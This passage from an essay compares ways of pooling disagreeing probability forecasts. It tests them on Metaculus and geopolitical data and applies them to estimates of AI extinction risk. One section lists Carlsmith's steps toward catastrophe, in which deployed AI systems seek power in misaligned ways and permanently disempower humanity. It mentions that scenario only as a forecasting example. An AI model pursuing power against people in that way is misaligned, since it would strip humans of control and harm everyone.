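Extremising also moves a probability away from 50%, which is a strange starting point for human extinction. Multiplying the log-odds of the XPT pair's geometric pool by 2 lowers it from 1.07% to 0.012%, as in the first row of the table. Someone who thinks the evidence has raised the probability from a very low prior should want to raise the pooled forecast instead.

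### What the wrong rule costs

To measure the loss from a mismatch, Tammet and colleagues simulated each process for 100,000 rounds and scored the pooled probabilities as bets. In each round, a bettor divides all their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the pooled probability, at even odds. If the pooled probability is 80%, a bettor with $100 puts $80 on "yes" and $20 on "no", and ends the round with $160 if the answer is yes or $40 if it is no. The score is the average growth in the bettor's money, on a scale where doubling counts as one bit. This is the logarithmic score with a different unit (one bit is about 0.69 nats) and a different zero.

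The table shows how many bits per round each rule fell short of a bettor who knew each round's true probability. The prior was 50% in the two rows with separate evidence.

| How the reports arose | Arithmetic | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two reports applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Separate evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Separate evidence, both sources double their log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

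These shortfalls compound over repeated rounds. With separate evidence, someone using the arithmetic pool would have about half as much money as the ideal bettor after ten rounds, and about 1/478 as much after a hundred. A wrong prior also causes a shortfall, which was 0.056 bits per round when the multiplicative pool assumed a prior of 50% and the true prior was 30%.

The largest losses in the table come from averaging when we should multiply, or the reverse. Choosing the wrong average causes a much smaller loss, but this is partly because the simulated reports were rarely as far apart as estimates of AI risk. If one person says 90%, another says 1%, and each is equally likely to be right, using the geometric pool instead of the arithmetic one increases the expected loss by 0.17 bits.

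A test that only counts right and wrong answers can miss these differences. With two reports and a prior of 50%, all three rules always give a result on the same side of 50%, so they would get the same score.

### Updating before or after pooling

Philosophers and statisticians have also compared the rules by listing properties a good rule should have and checking which rules have them. Defenders of the geometric pool most often cite external Bayesianity. A rule has this property if updating on shared evidence before pooling gives the same result as updating after.

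Suppose the estimates are again 90% and 1%, and everyone learns some news that is three times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The news triples the members' odds from 9 and 1/99 to 27 and 1/33, or probabilities of 96.4% and 2.9%.

| | Before the news | Members update, then pool | Pool, then update the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pool | 45.5% | 49.7% | 71.5% |
| Geometric pool | 23.2% | 47.5% | 47.5% |

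The geometric pool comes out the same whether people update on the news before or after their forecasts are averaged, because the news adds log 3 to everyone's log-odds and so adds log 3 to their average. With the arithmetic pool, the group has to choose an order, because the news raises the pooled probability by four percentage points if everyone updates first and by 26 if the group averages first.

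The multiplicative pool also fails this test if we keep the same prior. If two members each triple their odds, the combined odds become nine times as high. We can fix this by treating the news as shared evidence and tripling the prior odds too.

Arithmetic pooling gives the same answer whether we pool before or after the news, provided we update the weights as well as the estimates. Suppose one of the two members is right and we think the chances are even. The member at 90% gave news like this a probability about 2.7 times as high as the member at 1% did, so the first member's chance of being right should rise from 50% to 73%. Averaging the updated estimates, 96.4% and 2.9%, with the new weights gives 71.5%, exactly what we get by updating the pool. So if one of the members is right, 71.5% is the correct answer, and the 49.7% comes from holding the weights fixed when the news should have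 changed them. External Bayesianity is therefore an objection to arithmetic pooling only when the weights are fixed.

### A company that can't win

*Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) shows what can go wrong for a group that keeps its weights fixed. The directors of an imaginary company, Acme Corp, form two equal blocs. One bloc thinks an anvil factory has a 2/3 chance of succeeding and a balloon factory has a 1/3 chance. The other thinks the reverse. Both consider the two factories' successes independent, and the company bets according to the arithmetic pool of their probabilities.

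A stockbroker offers Acme a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Each bloc puts the chance of this at 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. The expected payout is about $20,560, so Acme takes the bet.

A year later, the anvil factory fails, so the first bet will pay only if the balloon factory succeeds. The stockbroker then offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails. The arithmetic pool for balloons is 1/2, so the expected payout is $18,500 and Acme accepts. It has spent $38,000 on two bets, exactly one of which will pay $37,000. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the stockbroker would have offered the opposite second bet, with the same result. Acme loses $1,000 whatever happens, even if the stockbroker explains the plan in advance.

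No director betting alone would be caught like this, because each bloc would refuse the second bet in one of the two cases. The company is caught because its arithmetic pool for balloons stays at 1/2 after the anvil factory fails, whereas a single reasoner who started with the pooled probabilities for all four outcomes would have changed their probability for balloons.

| | Both succeed | Only anvils | Only balloons | Neither |
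|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-anvil bloc | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Pro-balloon bloc | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 |
| Arithmetic pool | 2/9 | 5/18 | 5/18 | 2/9 |
| Geometric pool | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the arithmetic row, the chance that balloons succeed given that anvils fail is (5/18) / (5/18 + 4/18) = 5/9, so a company that updated its pool would refuse the second bet. With the geometric pool, the chance that exactly one factory succeeds is 1/2, so the first bet has an expected payout of only $18,500 and Acme refuses it.

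The geometric pool provides this protection by overriding the directors on points where they all agreed, namely the 5/9 and the judgment that the first bet was a good one. Russell and colleagues prove that, for two people and at least three possible outcomes, any rule that treats the people alike and gives the same result whether they pool before or after learning a fact must sometimes replace a probability on which they agree.

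They also prove that weighted geometric pools are the only rules with the following three properties:

- Pooling and then learning a fact gives the same result as learning it and then pooling.
- A tiny change in someone's probabilities never makes the pool jump.
- The rule works the same way whatever the outcomes happen to be about.

If the rule must also treat all members alike and return their shared probabilities when they agree about everything, only the equally weighted geometric pool is left.

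### Marginalisation and independence

A rule satisfies marginalisation if the pooled probability of an event doesn't depend on how finely we divide up the possibilities. The arithmetic pool satisfies it and the geometric pool doesn't, as the example of the monster under the bed showed. In the Acme example, both directors give a probability of 5/9 that exactly one factory will succeed. The geometric pool of those two probabilities is 5/9, but pooling geometrically over all four outcomes gives 1/2 for the same event.

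Russell and colleagues show from earlier results that no pooling rule can both satisfy marginalisation and give the same answer whether the group pools before or after learning a fact, unless the rule copies one member's probabilities.

A pooling method preserves independence if any two events that every member considers independent are also independent in the pool. Both of Acme's blocs consider the factories independent. The arithmetic pool gives each factory a 1/2 chance of success, but it gives a 2/9 chance that both succeed, rather than the 1/4 that independence requires. The geometric pool gives 1/4, but geometric pooling is guaranteed to preserve independence only when there are at most four possible outcomes.

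| Property | Arithmetic pool, fixed weights | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| External Bayesianity | No | Yes |
| Marginalisation | Yes | No |
| Preserves independence | No | Only with up to four outcomes |
| Keeps a probability on which everyone agrees | Yes | Not always, with three or more outcomes |

Preservation of independence is less attractive than it sounds. Russell and colleagues repeat an example from the mathematician Carl Wagner in which two people disagree about a die. One thinks the die is fair, which makes rolling an even number independent of rolling a multiple of three. The other thinks it is loaded, but in a way that happens to leave the two events independent. It is hard to see why a compromise between their probabilities should keep this coincidence. The property matters more when someone multiplies the pooled probabilities of several steps, because the result may differ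 from pooling each group's final probability.

For a single yes/no question, marginalisation and independence give little reason to prefer one average over the other. External Bayesianity is still relevant, since the example with 90% and 1% involves only one event. How much it matters depends on why people are pooling. Acme has to place bets as a group, and a rule that lets a stockbroker take its money is clearly bad for it. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about how serious the same failure is for an individual deciding what to believe after learning that others disagree. The argument from external Bayesianity is therefore stronger for social pooling than for epistemic pooling.

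### Does geometric pooling recover other people's evidence?

Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, defend the geometric pool as a way of learning from others. In their setting, everyone starts with the same prior over all the ways the world might be. Each person then privately learns something true that rules out some possibilities, updates on it, and announces their new probability for every possibility. Baccelli and Stewart prove that the geometric pool of these announcements is exactly what someone would believe after learning everyone's evidence, and no other pooling method gives this result in their setting.

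In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, two people share a prior for the results of two coin tosses: 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails, and 1/6 for each mixed result. The first person sees only the first toss, which lands heads, and updates to 2/3 for two heads and 1/3 for heads then tails. The second person sees only the second toss, which lands tails, and updates to 2/3 for two tails and 1/3 for heads then tails. Together they know that the result was heads then tails. The geometric pool gives this result 100%, because it is the only one to which neither person gives zero. The arithmetic pool gives it 1/3 and splits the other 2/3 between two results that one person or the other has ruled out.

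So letting one person's zero veto a possibility, which looked like a defect in surveys of AI risk, is useful here, because in Baccelli and Stewart's setting people assign zero only when they know that possibility is false. The weights don't matter as long as none of them is zero, since the zeros alone determine the result.

Pettigrew and Weisberg raise three objections. First, other rules, including one based on the harmonic mean, also give the right answer in these cases but differ from the geometric pool elsewhere. (Baccelli and Stewart's uniqueness claim covers only announcements that could arise in their setting.) Second, if the two people have different priors, the geometric pool mixes their priors as well as their evidence, and someone may want to use another person's evidence without adopting their prior. Third, each person must announce a probability for every possible sequence of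 tosses, when it would be easier to say what they saw.

The last objection is especially serious for AI risk. A survey usually collects one number for extinction, and a respondent who gives 3% hasn't said which possible futures they have ruled out. Baccelli and Stewart acknowledge that their main result requires people to reveal their full probabilities, so it doesn't support taking the geometric pool of two single numbers such as 3% and 0.38%.

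Pettigrew and Weisberg then consider people who report their probabilities for an underlying rate, such as how often a coin lands heads. If one person has seen 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other has seen 30 heads in a different 100, the geometric pool of their views about the coin is what they would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200, so the pool is centered on the right rate but is as spread out as if they had only half the evidence.

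Multiplying recovers all of the evidence only the first time people pool. Suppose one person tosses heads and then tails, the other tosses two tails, and they pool after each toss. With the multiplicative pool, the second round counts the first round's tosses again. They end up with the beliefs they would hold after two heads in six tosses, a rate of 1/3, when they have seen one head in four. The geometric pool gives the correct rate of 1/4 however often they pool. This is a good reason to be wary of multiplying published estimates of AI risk, because forecasters have often read one another's estimates before making their own.

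The correct average also depends on whether we are pooling views about a rate or forecasts of a single event. Suppose two teams test an AI model on different sets of 20 tasks, and the model fails 12 of the first team's tasks and 18 of the second's. If both teams start with a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely, the first team gives a 59.1% chance that the model will fail the next task, and the second gives 86.4%.

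| Method | Chance of failing the next task |
|---|---|
| Geometric pool of the teams' views about the rate | 72.7% |
| Arithmetic pool of the two forecasts | 72.7% |
| Geometric pool of the two forecasts | 75.2% |
| Using all 40 results | 73.8% |

The first two rows match because of a theorem by Pettigrew and Weisberg, which covers samples of equal size and a wide range of priors. An argument for pooling views about a rate geometrically can therefore support pooling the resulting forecasts arithmetically. Pettigrew and Weisberg conclude that geometric pooling is "a mixed bag" for extracting other people's evidence.

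### Combining the evidence instead

In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) think it is a mistake to start from the probabilities. In their example, Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses and Beatrice has seen 3 heads in 10, so both give heads a probability of 0.3. Any average of the two is also 0.3, but it doesn't show how firmly the group should hold that view. If the next ten tosses all land heads, the frequency of heads rises to 65% for Beatrice but only to 36% for Ahmed.

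The evidence-first method combines what people have seen. If Ahmed and Beatrice watched different tosses, the group has 33 heads in 110. If they watched some of the same tosses, the group has to subtract the duplicates. The method also gives the same result whether the group updates before or after combining, because it counts each piece of evidence once.

This is clearly right when people can list their evidence. Babic and colleagues accept that their model gives no method for combining two analysts' predictions when someone has only the predictions and doesn't know what they are based on, though they think it can still show which combinations are reasonable. AI risk is harder still, because much of the evidence consists of arguments. Two people can read the same argument about whether AI systems would seek power and disagree about whether it is evidence of anything, so there is no agreed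 way to count it only once.

### Which assumptions fit AI catastrophe

The assumption of separate evidence fits badly here, because the groups that disagree about AI catastrophe mostly have access to the same published research, AI systems and arguments. Someone who works at an AI company may have seen results that outsiders haven't, but this can't explain most of the disagreement in the XPT, where participants spent four months explaining their forecasts to one another. Multiplicative pooling also requires dividing by a common prior, which the groups don't have. The pool of their two medians could be anything from 0.01% to 10% depending on the prior, and they disagree about the prior as much as they do about the forecast.

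If evidence isn't the main difference between the groups, pooling may not improve accuracy at all. Baccelli and Stewart quote the economist Robert Aumann, who thought that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense as a way of exchanging information but not when they have "'innate' differences in priors". This seems too strong, because a third person can reasonably be unsure which group has the better prior, even if both have exactly the same evidence. But Aumann's remark does imply that people should change their own probability after learning another group's only if they think it reflects something they have missed, such as a fact, an argument or a better way of judging.

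For someone who is uncertain in this way, the choice between the two averages depends on what kind of disagreement they think it is. Some disagreements are between rival models of the world. In the survey after the XPT, the experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. This suggests that the groups have different models of what would happen after AGI arrived. If one model is roughly right and we don't know which, the law of total probability applies and we should use the arithmetic pool.

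Other disagreements look more like noise. Two superforecasters with the same view of AI may give probabilities of 0.1% and 0.4% because it is hard to turn a vague sense of "very unlikely" into a number. In such cases it is reasonable to assume that the errors in log-odds are random, and therefore to use the geometric pool.

This suggests using a geometric pool or a median among people who share a model, and an arithmetic pool across models. The XPT's medians already roughly do the first step, and the arithmetic pool of the two is 1.69%. None of the theorems requires this procedure. It also depends on telling a rival model from a noisy estimate, which is often a matter of judgement.

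Forecasters may already have allowed for the possibility that the other side is right. Suppose the superforecasters' 0.38% comes from giving a 10% chance to the experts' view, in which the risk is 3%, and a 90% chance to their own, in which it is about 0.09%. To average the two views, we should use 3% and 0.09%. The arithmetic pool then falls slightly, from 1.69% to about 1.5%, while the geometric pool falls by about half, from 1.07% to about 0.5%.

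## How the two averages have performed on questions that resolved

The argument for geometric pooling among people who share a model assumes that their log-odds are as likely to be too high as too low. Questions that have already resolved can show whether this is true of real forecasters. Most of these checks use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

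### Geopolitics and trivia

The best-known comparison is in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by over 1,300 experts. Several of the researchers belonged to the Good Judgment Project, one of five university groups that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded from 2011 to 2015 to find better ways of collecting and combining forecasts.

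They compared the arithmetic pool, the median, the geometric pool and a few more complex rules. One of these, the beta-transformed linear pool, moves the arithmetic pool towards 0% or 100% along a fitted curve. Their own method, which extremises the geometric pool, had the best Brier score. The plain geometric pool beat both the arithmetic pool and the median, but did worse than some of the more complex rules.

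The winning method had an advantage because the team fitted its extremising factor to the data. *Aggregating forecasts*, a short note on the study, reports that the factor with the best Brier score was between 1.16 and 3.92. It adds that the method won even though the real forecasts did not follow the statistical distribution the method assumes.

Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, also had their best results with log-odds. The best of their simpler models corrected each person's forecasts for miscalibration and then averaged the log-odds. Its Brier score was 26.7% better than that of simple averaging, and it did better on 86% of the problems. But this method makes two changes at once, so we can't credit the whole improvement to log-odds.

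In an older experiment from 1978, David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 general-knowledge questions, and the two pools performed about equally well. The individual probabilities in his study were all between 5% and 95%, a range in which the two pools rarely differ by much. In simulated groups of ten whose estimates mostly fall between 10% and 90%, the pools are usually within three percentage points of each other. When the range widens to roughly 1% to 99%, the gap can reach 18 points. Seaver's result is therefore weak evidence about which pool is better when people disagree strongly.

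### Resolved questions on Metaculus

The largest direct comparison is an informal analysis from 2021, which scored several rules on 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. The typical question had 78 forecasters. The analysis calculated each pool twice, once with equal weights and once with more weight on recently updated forecasts, as Metaculus did. The log loss in the table is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better in every column.

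| Rule | Brier, recency weights | Log loss, recency weights | Brier, equal weights | Log loss, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool | 0.116 | 0.370 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.380 | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Arithmetic pool | 0.122 | 0.392 | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric pool came first and the arithmetic pool last on both scores and with both sets of weights. This held even for the Brier score, which is paired with the arithmetic pool in the max-min argument. Evidently, we can't use a worst-case guarantee to predict which rule will do better on ordinary questions.

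The geometric pool's lead is small. With recency weights, its Brier score is about 5% lower than the arithmetic pool's, and the analysis gives no margin of error. Adding recency weights to the geometric pool improved its score by 0.014, more than the 0.006 gained by switching from the arithmetic to the geometric pool. Metaculus's own formula, which took forecasters' track records into account, scored 0.110, but on only 722 of the questions, and it had more recently been doing worse than the simpler rules.

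Recency probably helps so much because news arrives while a question is open, and old forecasts don't reflect it. The effect should be weaker for a question about 2100, because a typical month brings little decisive news about it.

Metaculus forecasters also tended to overestimate the chance that the answer would be "yes", perhaps because people write questions about dramatic events that usually don't happen. The analysis included a cruder rule, the geometric mean of the probabilities without any rescaling, which gives a lower number than the geometric pool unless everyone agrees. With recency weights it scored 0.114, slightly better than the geometric pool. It did much worse when the analyst reversed the questions so that "yes" became "no". In a later rerun, it no longer beat the geometric pool even on the original questions.

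The same bias may have helped the geometric pool a little. Only about 36% of the questions resolved "yes", so many forecasts were presumably below 50%, where the geometric pool tends to be lower than the arithmetic one. If forecasts were too high on average, the lower pool would look better. For AI catastrophe, the experts and superforecasters disagree about whether forecasts are too high or too low.

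### Why a pool can be too cautious

Both averages are often too close to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two explanations.

Because the probability scale has ends, an arithmetic pool can be too moderate. Suppose the best possible forecast is 99%. A person can err upwards by at most one percentage point but downwards by much more, so the arithmetic pool of many such forecasts will be below 99%. Baron and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the median, and arguably doesn't affect the average log-odds either, because the log-odds scale has no ends.

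The other explanation applies to all three rules. A sensible forecaster who knows they are missing some of the evidence will stay closer to 50% than their own evidence alone would suggest. If many people do this, and each is missing something different, the group knows more than any member, but its average forecast is still as cautious as a typical member's. The pool can therefore be underconfident even when each forecaster is well calibrated.

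Neyman illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Two people each see one flip land heads, so both give a 2/3 chance of heads on the next flip. The right pooled probability is 2/3 if they watched the same flip and 3/4 if they watched different flips, but either average gives 2/3 in both cases. We would have to multiply the log-odds by about 1.58 to get from 2/3 to 3/4, and we can't know from the two forecasts alone whether we should.

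Baron and colleagues tested extremising on 80 two-outcome questions about international events from the first year of the same research project. For each question, they split the forecasters into two halves by self-rated expertise. For the less expert half, the best factor for the arithmetic pool was 3.08, which cut the Brier score from 0.196 to 0.139. For the more expert half, the best factor was 2.43, which cut the score from 0.187 to 0.148. The smaller factor for the more expert half fits their second explanation, since people who already have most of the evidence have less reason to move their forecasts towards 50%.

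These improvements are probably larger than a forecaster could expect in advance. Baron and colleagues chose the factors that worked best on the questions they were scoring. They also left out one question they considered misleading. The average forecast on it was on the wrong side of 50%, so extremising would have made the score worse. In later research they found cases where the best factor was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme.

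### Choosing a factor in advance

A theoretical argument for a particular factor would avoid the problem of hindsight. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for such an argument by imagining an opponent who tries to make the pool perform as badly as possible by choosing how the experts' evidence is related.

No rule can guarantee anything without some limit on the opponent. Suppose two experts each see the result of a different fair coin flip, and the question is whether the coins match. Each expert says 50% whatever they see, although together they know the answer. No formula can recover it from two reports of 50%. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume diminishing returns, meaning roughly that each extra expert's information is worth less when we already have the others'.

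They measure a rule by how much it reduces expected squared error relative to the prior, as a share of the reduction possible with all the evidence. With six experts, trusting one at random guarantees about 17% of the possible improvement, averaging 28.5%, and averaging followed by extremising 35.6%. The best extremising factor depends on the number of experts and approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the group grows.

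This result covers the arithmetic mean of estimates of any quantity, so applying the factor to log-odds is an extrapolation. The factor also moves the average away from the prior, which is not necessarily 50%.

On the Metaculus data, extremising the geometric pool by multiplying its log-odds by 2.5 improved its Brier score slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened its log loss from 0.370 to 0.386. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, and a factor of 2.5 evidently produced too many of them. Smaller factors did better. The next table comes from a second analysis, which applied the same method to 899 questions with recency weights.

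| Rule | Brier | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic pool | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Arithmetic pool, extremised by 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Geometric pool | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Geometric pool, extremised by 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Geometric pool, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Geometric pool, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The factors of 1.60 and 1.55 are roughly the best in hindsight. Neyman and Roughgarden's factor did about as well without any fitting. The best result in the table came from using 36% as the starting point, but that is the share of these questions that resolved "yes", which nobody knew when they were forecasting.

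The improvement also may not last. By Metaculus's own measure, its community was 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% afterwards. If a crowd has been underconfident, some factor above 1 will always improve its past forecasts, but the same factor will make its forecasts worse once the crowd has corrected itself. In a fairer test, the factor that worked best on the previous 100 questions was applied to the next ones. Over roughly the last 200 questions, this method performed almost the same as the plain geometric pool.

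### Is the geometric pool better, or only more extreme?

The geometric pool usually gives more extreme probabilities than the arithmetic pool. If a crowd is underconfident, any rule that makes its forecasts more extreme will tend to score better. The geometric pool's good record may therefore be due to this effect rather than to any special merit of log-odds.

The second Metaculus table supports this explanation. Before either pool is extremised, the geometric pool scores better than the arithmetic pool by 0.006 on the Brier score and 0.022 on log loss. Extremising each pool by the factor that gives it the best score shrinks these differences to 0.001 and 0.005, which removes roughly four-fifths of the geometric pool's advantage.

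Baron and colleagues' results show a similar effect with the median. Among the more expert forecasters, the median scored better than the arithmetic pool before extremising (0.176 against 0.187, where lower is better) but worse afterwards (0.160 against 0.148). A ranking of unadjusted averages can depend more on how extreme each average is than on how well it combines the forecasts.

But underconfidence doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. On 330 more recent Metaculus questions, from a period when the community was better calibrated, the geometric pool still scored better, with 0.090 against 0.094 on the Brier score and 0.290 against 0.310 on log loss. Its lead on log loss was nearly as large as before, and it should have shrunk more if the pool had only been correcting the community's underconfidence.

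Baron and colleagues also thought that averaging log-odds did slightly better than averaging probabilities in their data. They cautioned that this might depend on how precise forecasters are when they give extreme probabilities. Nearly all forecasts of extinction from AI are extreme, and nobody knows how precise they are.

### Whether the results carry over to AI extinction

These tests barely cover the range of probabilities in dispute over AI extinction. The code behind the Metaculus comparison handles only whole percentages from 1% to 99%. In that format, the XPT superforecasters' forecasts of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 and 0.0001% for extinction by 2030 would both become 1%. The tests therefore can't show how the two averages perform when one forecaster says 1% and another says one in a million, which is where the averages differ most as a ratio.

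A larger sample of ordinary questions wouldn't fix this, because rare events provide little information about which rule is right. For the XPT's two medians, the arithmetic pool is 1.69% and the geometric pool is 1.07%. If the two pools gave these numbers on every question in a set of independent questions, and one pool was perfectly calibrated, we would need roughly 2,000 questions before we could expect evidence of 20 to 1 in its favour. That is more than twice as many as in the whole Metaculus comparison, and every question would have to be about an event with a chance of one or two percent.

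The resolved questions also cover much shorter periods than forecasts of AI catastrophe. The geopolitical questions in the Good Judgment Project's first year were open for 56 days on average. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) uses a larger set of 166 events, but all of them fell within about 19 months. Researchers disagree about whether long-range forecasting works at all. *Long range subjective probability* aims only to find any topics on which long-range geopolitical forecasters have "a sporting chance" of doing well enough to make sceptics reconsider. Short-range forecasters also learn from their mistakes, as the Metaculus community apparently did when it became less underconfident, whereas someone who forecasts extinction by 2100 gets no such feedback.

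Of these methods, extremising transfers least well from resolved questions to AI catastrophe. The six Samotsvety forecasters' geometric pool for an AI calamity is 9.7%, and the factors that Satopää and colleagues found plausible would lower it to somewhere between 7% and 0.016%. The choice of starting point matters even more. A factor of 1.73 turns 9.7% into 2.1% if we move it away from 50%, but into 77% if we move it away from a prior of 0.1%. On Metaculus, the share of past questions that resolved "yes" is a reasonable starting point, but we have no comparable set of past cases for human extinction.

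Forecasts by language models could eventually provide a better test of the two averages. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was highly competitive with the consensus on liquid prediction markets, though in a modest sample. Such a system could forecast thousands of unlikely short-term events, which would be tedious for people, and researchers could then compare the two averages on probabilities below 1%. If they used past events, they would have to prevent the model's search from turning up information from after the forecast date, a problem that *AIA Forecaster* examines at length. Copies of one model also share their training and often their sources, so they would have less independent evidence to combine than a human crowd, and the best extremising factor for them might be quite different.

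Defenders of the geometric pool can accept most of these limits and still recommend it. Someone who needs a number now has to use some rule, and the arithmetic pool did slightly worse on the same questions. Its record on forecasts below 1% is neither longer nor better than the geometric pool's. It would be odd to abandon the geometric pool because its record is incomplete, unless we have a specific reason to think that the ranking reverses for rare events.

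Disagreement between camps is a reason to prefer the arithmetic pool. On most Metaculus questions, dozens of people read the same news and give somewhat different numbers, so much of the variation is plausibly noise, which averaging log-odds handles well. The XPT's experts and superforecasters, however, seem to have rival models of AI. Averaging log-odds had a 5% better Brier score on questions about other subjects, but that is weak evidence against using the arithmetic pool for these two groups.

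The reply is more convincing for a group like Samotsvety, whose members are experienced forecasters who work together and so are more like the people in these tests. Based on the track record, the default for them would be the geometric pool of 9.7% rather than the arithmetic pool of 17.3%. Even within such a group, estimates of 1% and 40% may reflect different models of what AI will do, and a forecaster who thought so would have good reason to choose the arithmetic pool.

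## Pooling within a chain of steps: the "Dissolving AI Risk" estimate

Some forecasters estimate the probability of catastrophe by breaking the path to it into steps, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying the results. When several people do this, their answers can be pooled at each step or only at the end. Both this choice and the choice of average can change the estimate. The best-documented example is Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), which used a survey of 42 people to put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6%. The same answers can also give 9.7% or 18.7%.

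### Carlsmith's chain

Bates took the steps from a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, who thought six things would have to happen for AI to cause an existential catastrophe before 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build aligned systems, which pursue what people intend, than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
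4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and do enormous damage.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
6. The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so Carlsmith could multiply them even though the steps are related. If it rains on half of all days and the bus is late on 80% of rainy days, then 40% of days have rain and a late bus. Carlsmith's six probabilities multiplied to about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to about 10%.

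Bates wrote for a competition in which the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, sought arguments that could change its views on AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is invented, and said that an estimate below 3% would be a major change. To match the fund's question, Bates assumed that AGI is invented, dropped the 2070 deadline and added a step in which nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task. His estimate therefore excludes catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AI.

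### The survey and the simulation

The respondents came from Astral Codex Ten and two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers often discuss AI risk. Fourteen of the 42 described themselves as at least marginally expert. The averages in the table are geometric pools.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
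| Aligned AI much harder to build at first | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| AGI permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Answer when asked directly about catastrophe | 23.2% | 39.1% |

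Bates then ran a simulation, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied in 2018 to the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations. In each of 5,000 runs, the computer picked a respondent at random for each of the six questions separately, then multiplied their answers. Each result is the forecast of an imaginary person whose opinions may come from six different people. About half of these imaginary forecasters put the risk below 3%, and about 5% put it at 50% or more.

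Many results are low because a single low answer makes the product low, and high answers on the other steps can't make up for it. Six answers of 60% multiply to about 4.7%. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and the product stays there even if the sixth answer is 100%. The effect requires substantial disagreement. When Bates replaced the survey answers with Carlsmith's own probabilities, each shifted by at most 1%, the results stayed close to Carlsmith's original estimate.

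### What each headline figure averages

The 18.7% comes from pooling the respondents' answers geometrically at each step and then multiplying the results. The 1.6% is the geometric pool of the 5,000 simulated products, and the 9.7% is their arithmetic pool. In answers to readers, Bates also multiplied each respondent's own six answers and then pooled the 42 products.

| Method | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
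|---|---|---|
| Pool each step, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then pool | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Multiply randomly drawn answers, then pool | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Geometric pooling gives both the highest and the lowest figure in the table because the pooled answers to the individual steps are all above 50%, while most of the final products are far below 50%.

Bates thinks the simulation gives such a low figure because people reason badly about uncertain steps and so overestimate the total risk. But uncertainty about the steps has no effect on the arithmetic pool here. When the computer draws each answer independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so we get 9.7% with or without a simulation, apart from small differences due to chance and missing answers. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from two changes of method, neither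 of which adds any information about AI. Pooling each step arithmetically instead of geometrically takes the estimate from 18.7% to 9.7%, and pooling the simulated products geometrically takes it to 1.6%.

### Two people and two steps

An example shows why the order matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. Anna gives each step 10%, so her probability of catastrophe is 1%. Ben gives each step 90%, so his is 81%.

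| Method | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Pool each step, then multiply | 25% | 25% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then pool | 41% | 17.2% |
| Multiply randomly drawn answers, then pool | 25% | 12.5% |

Both averages are 50% for each step, so multiplying the pooled steps gives 25%. The random draws give four equally likely products: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Two of these combine Anna's answer to one step with Ben's answer to the other, although neither of them holds both views.

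With the arithmetic pool, the difference between 41% and 25% is exactly the covariance of their answers, which measures how far high answers to one step go with high answers to the other:

average of p₁p₂ = (average of p₁) × (average of p₂) + covariance of p₁ and p₂

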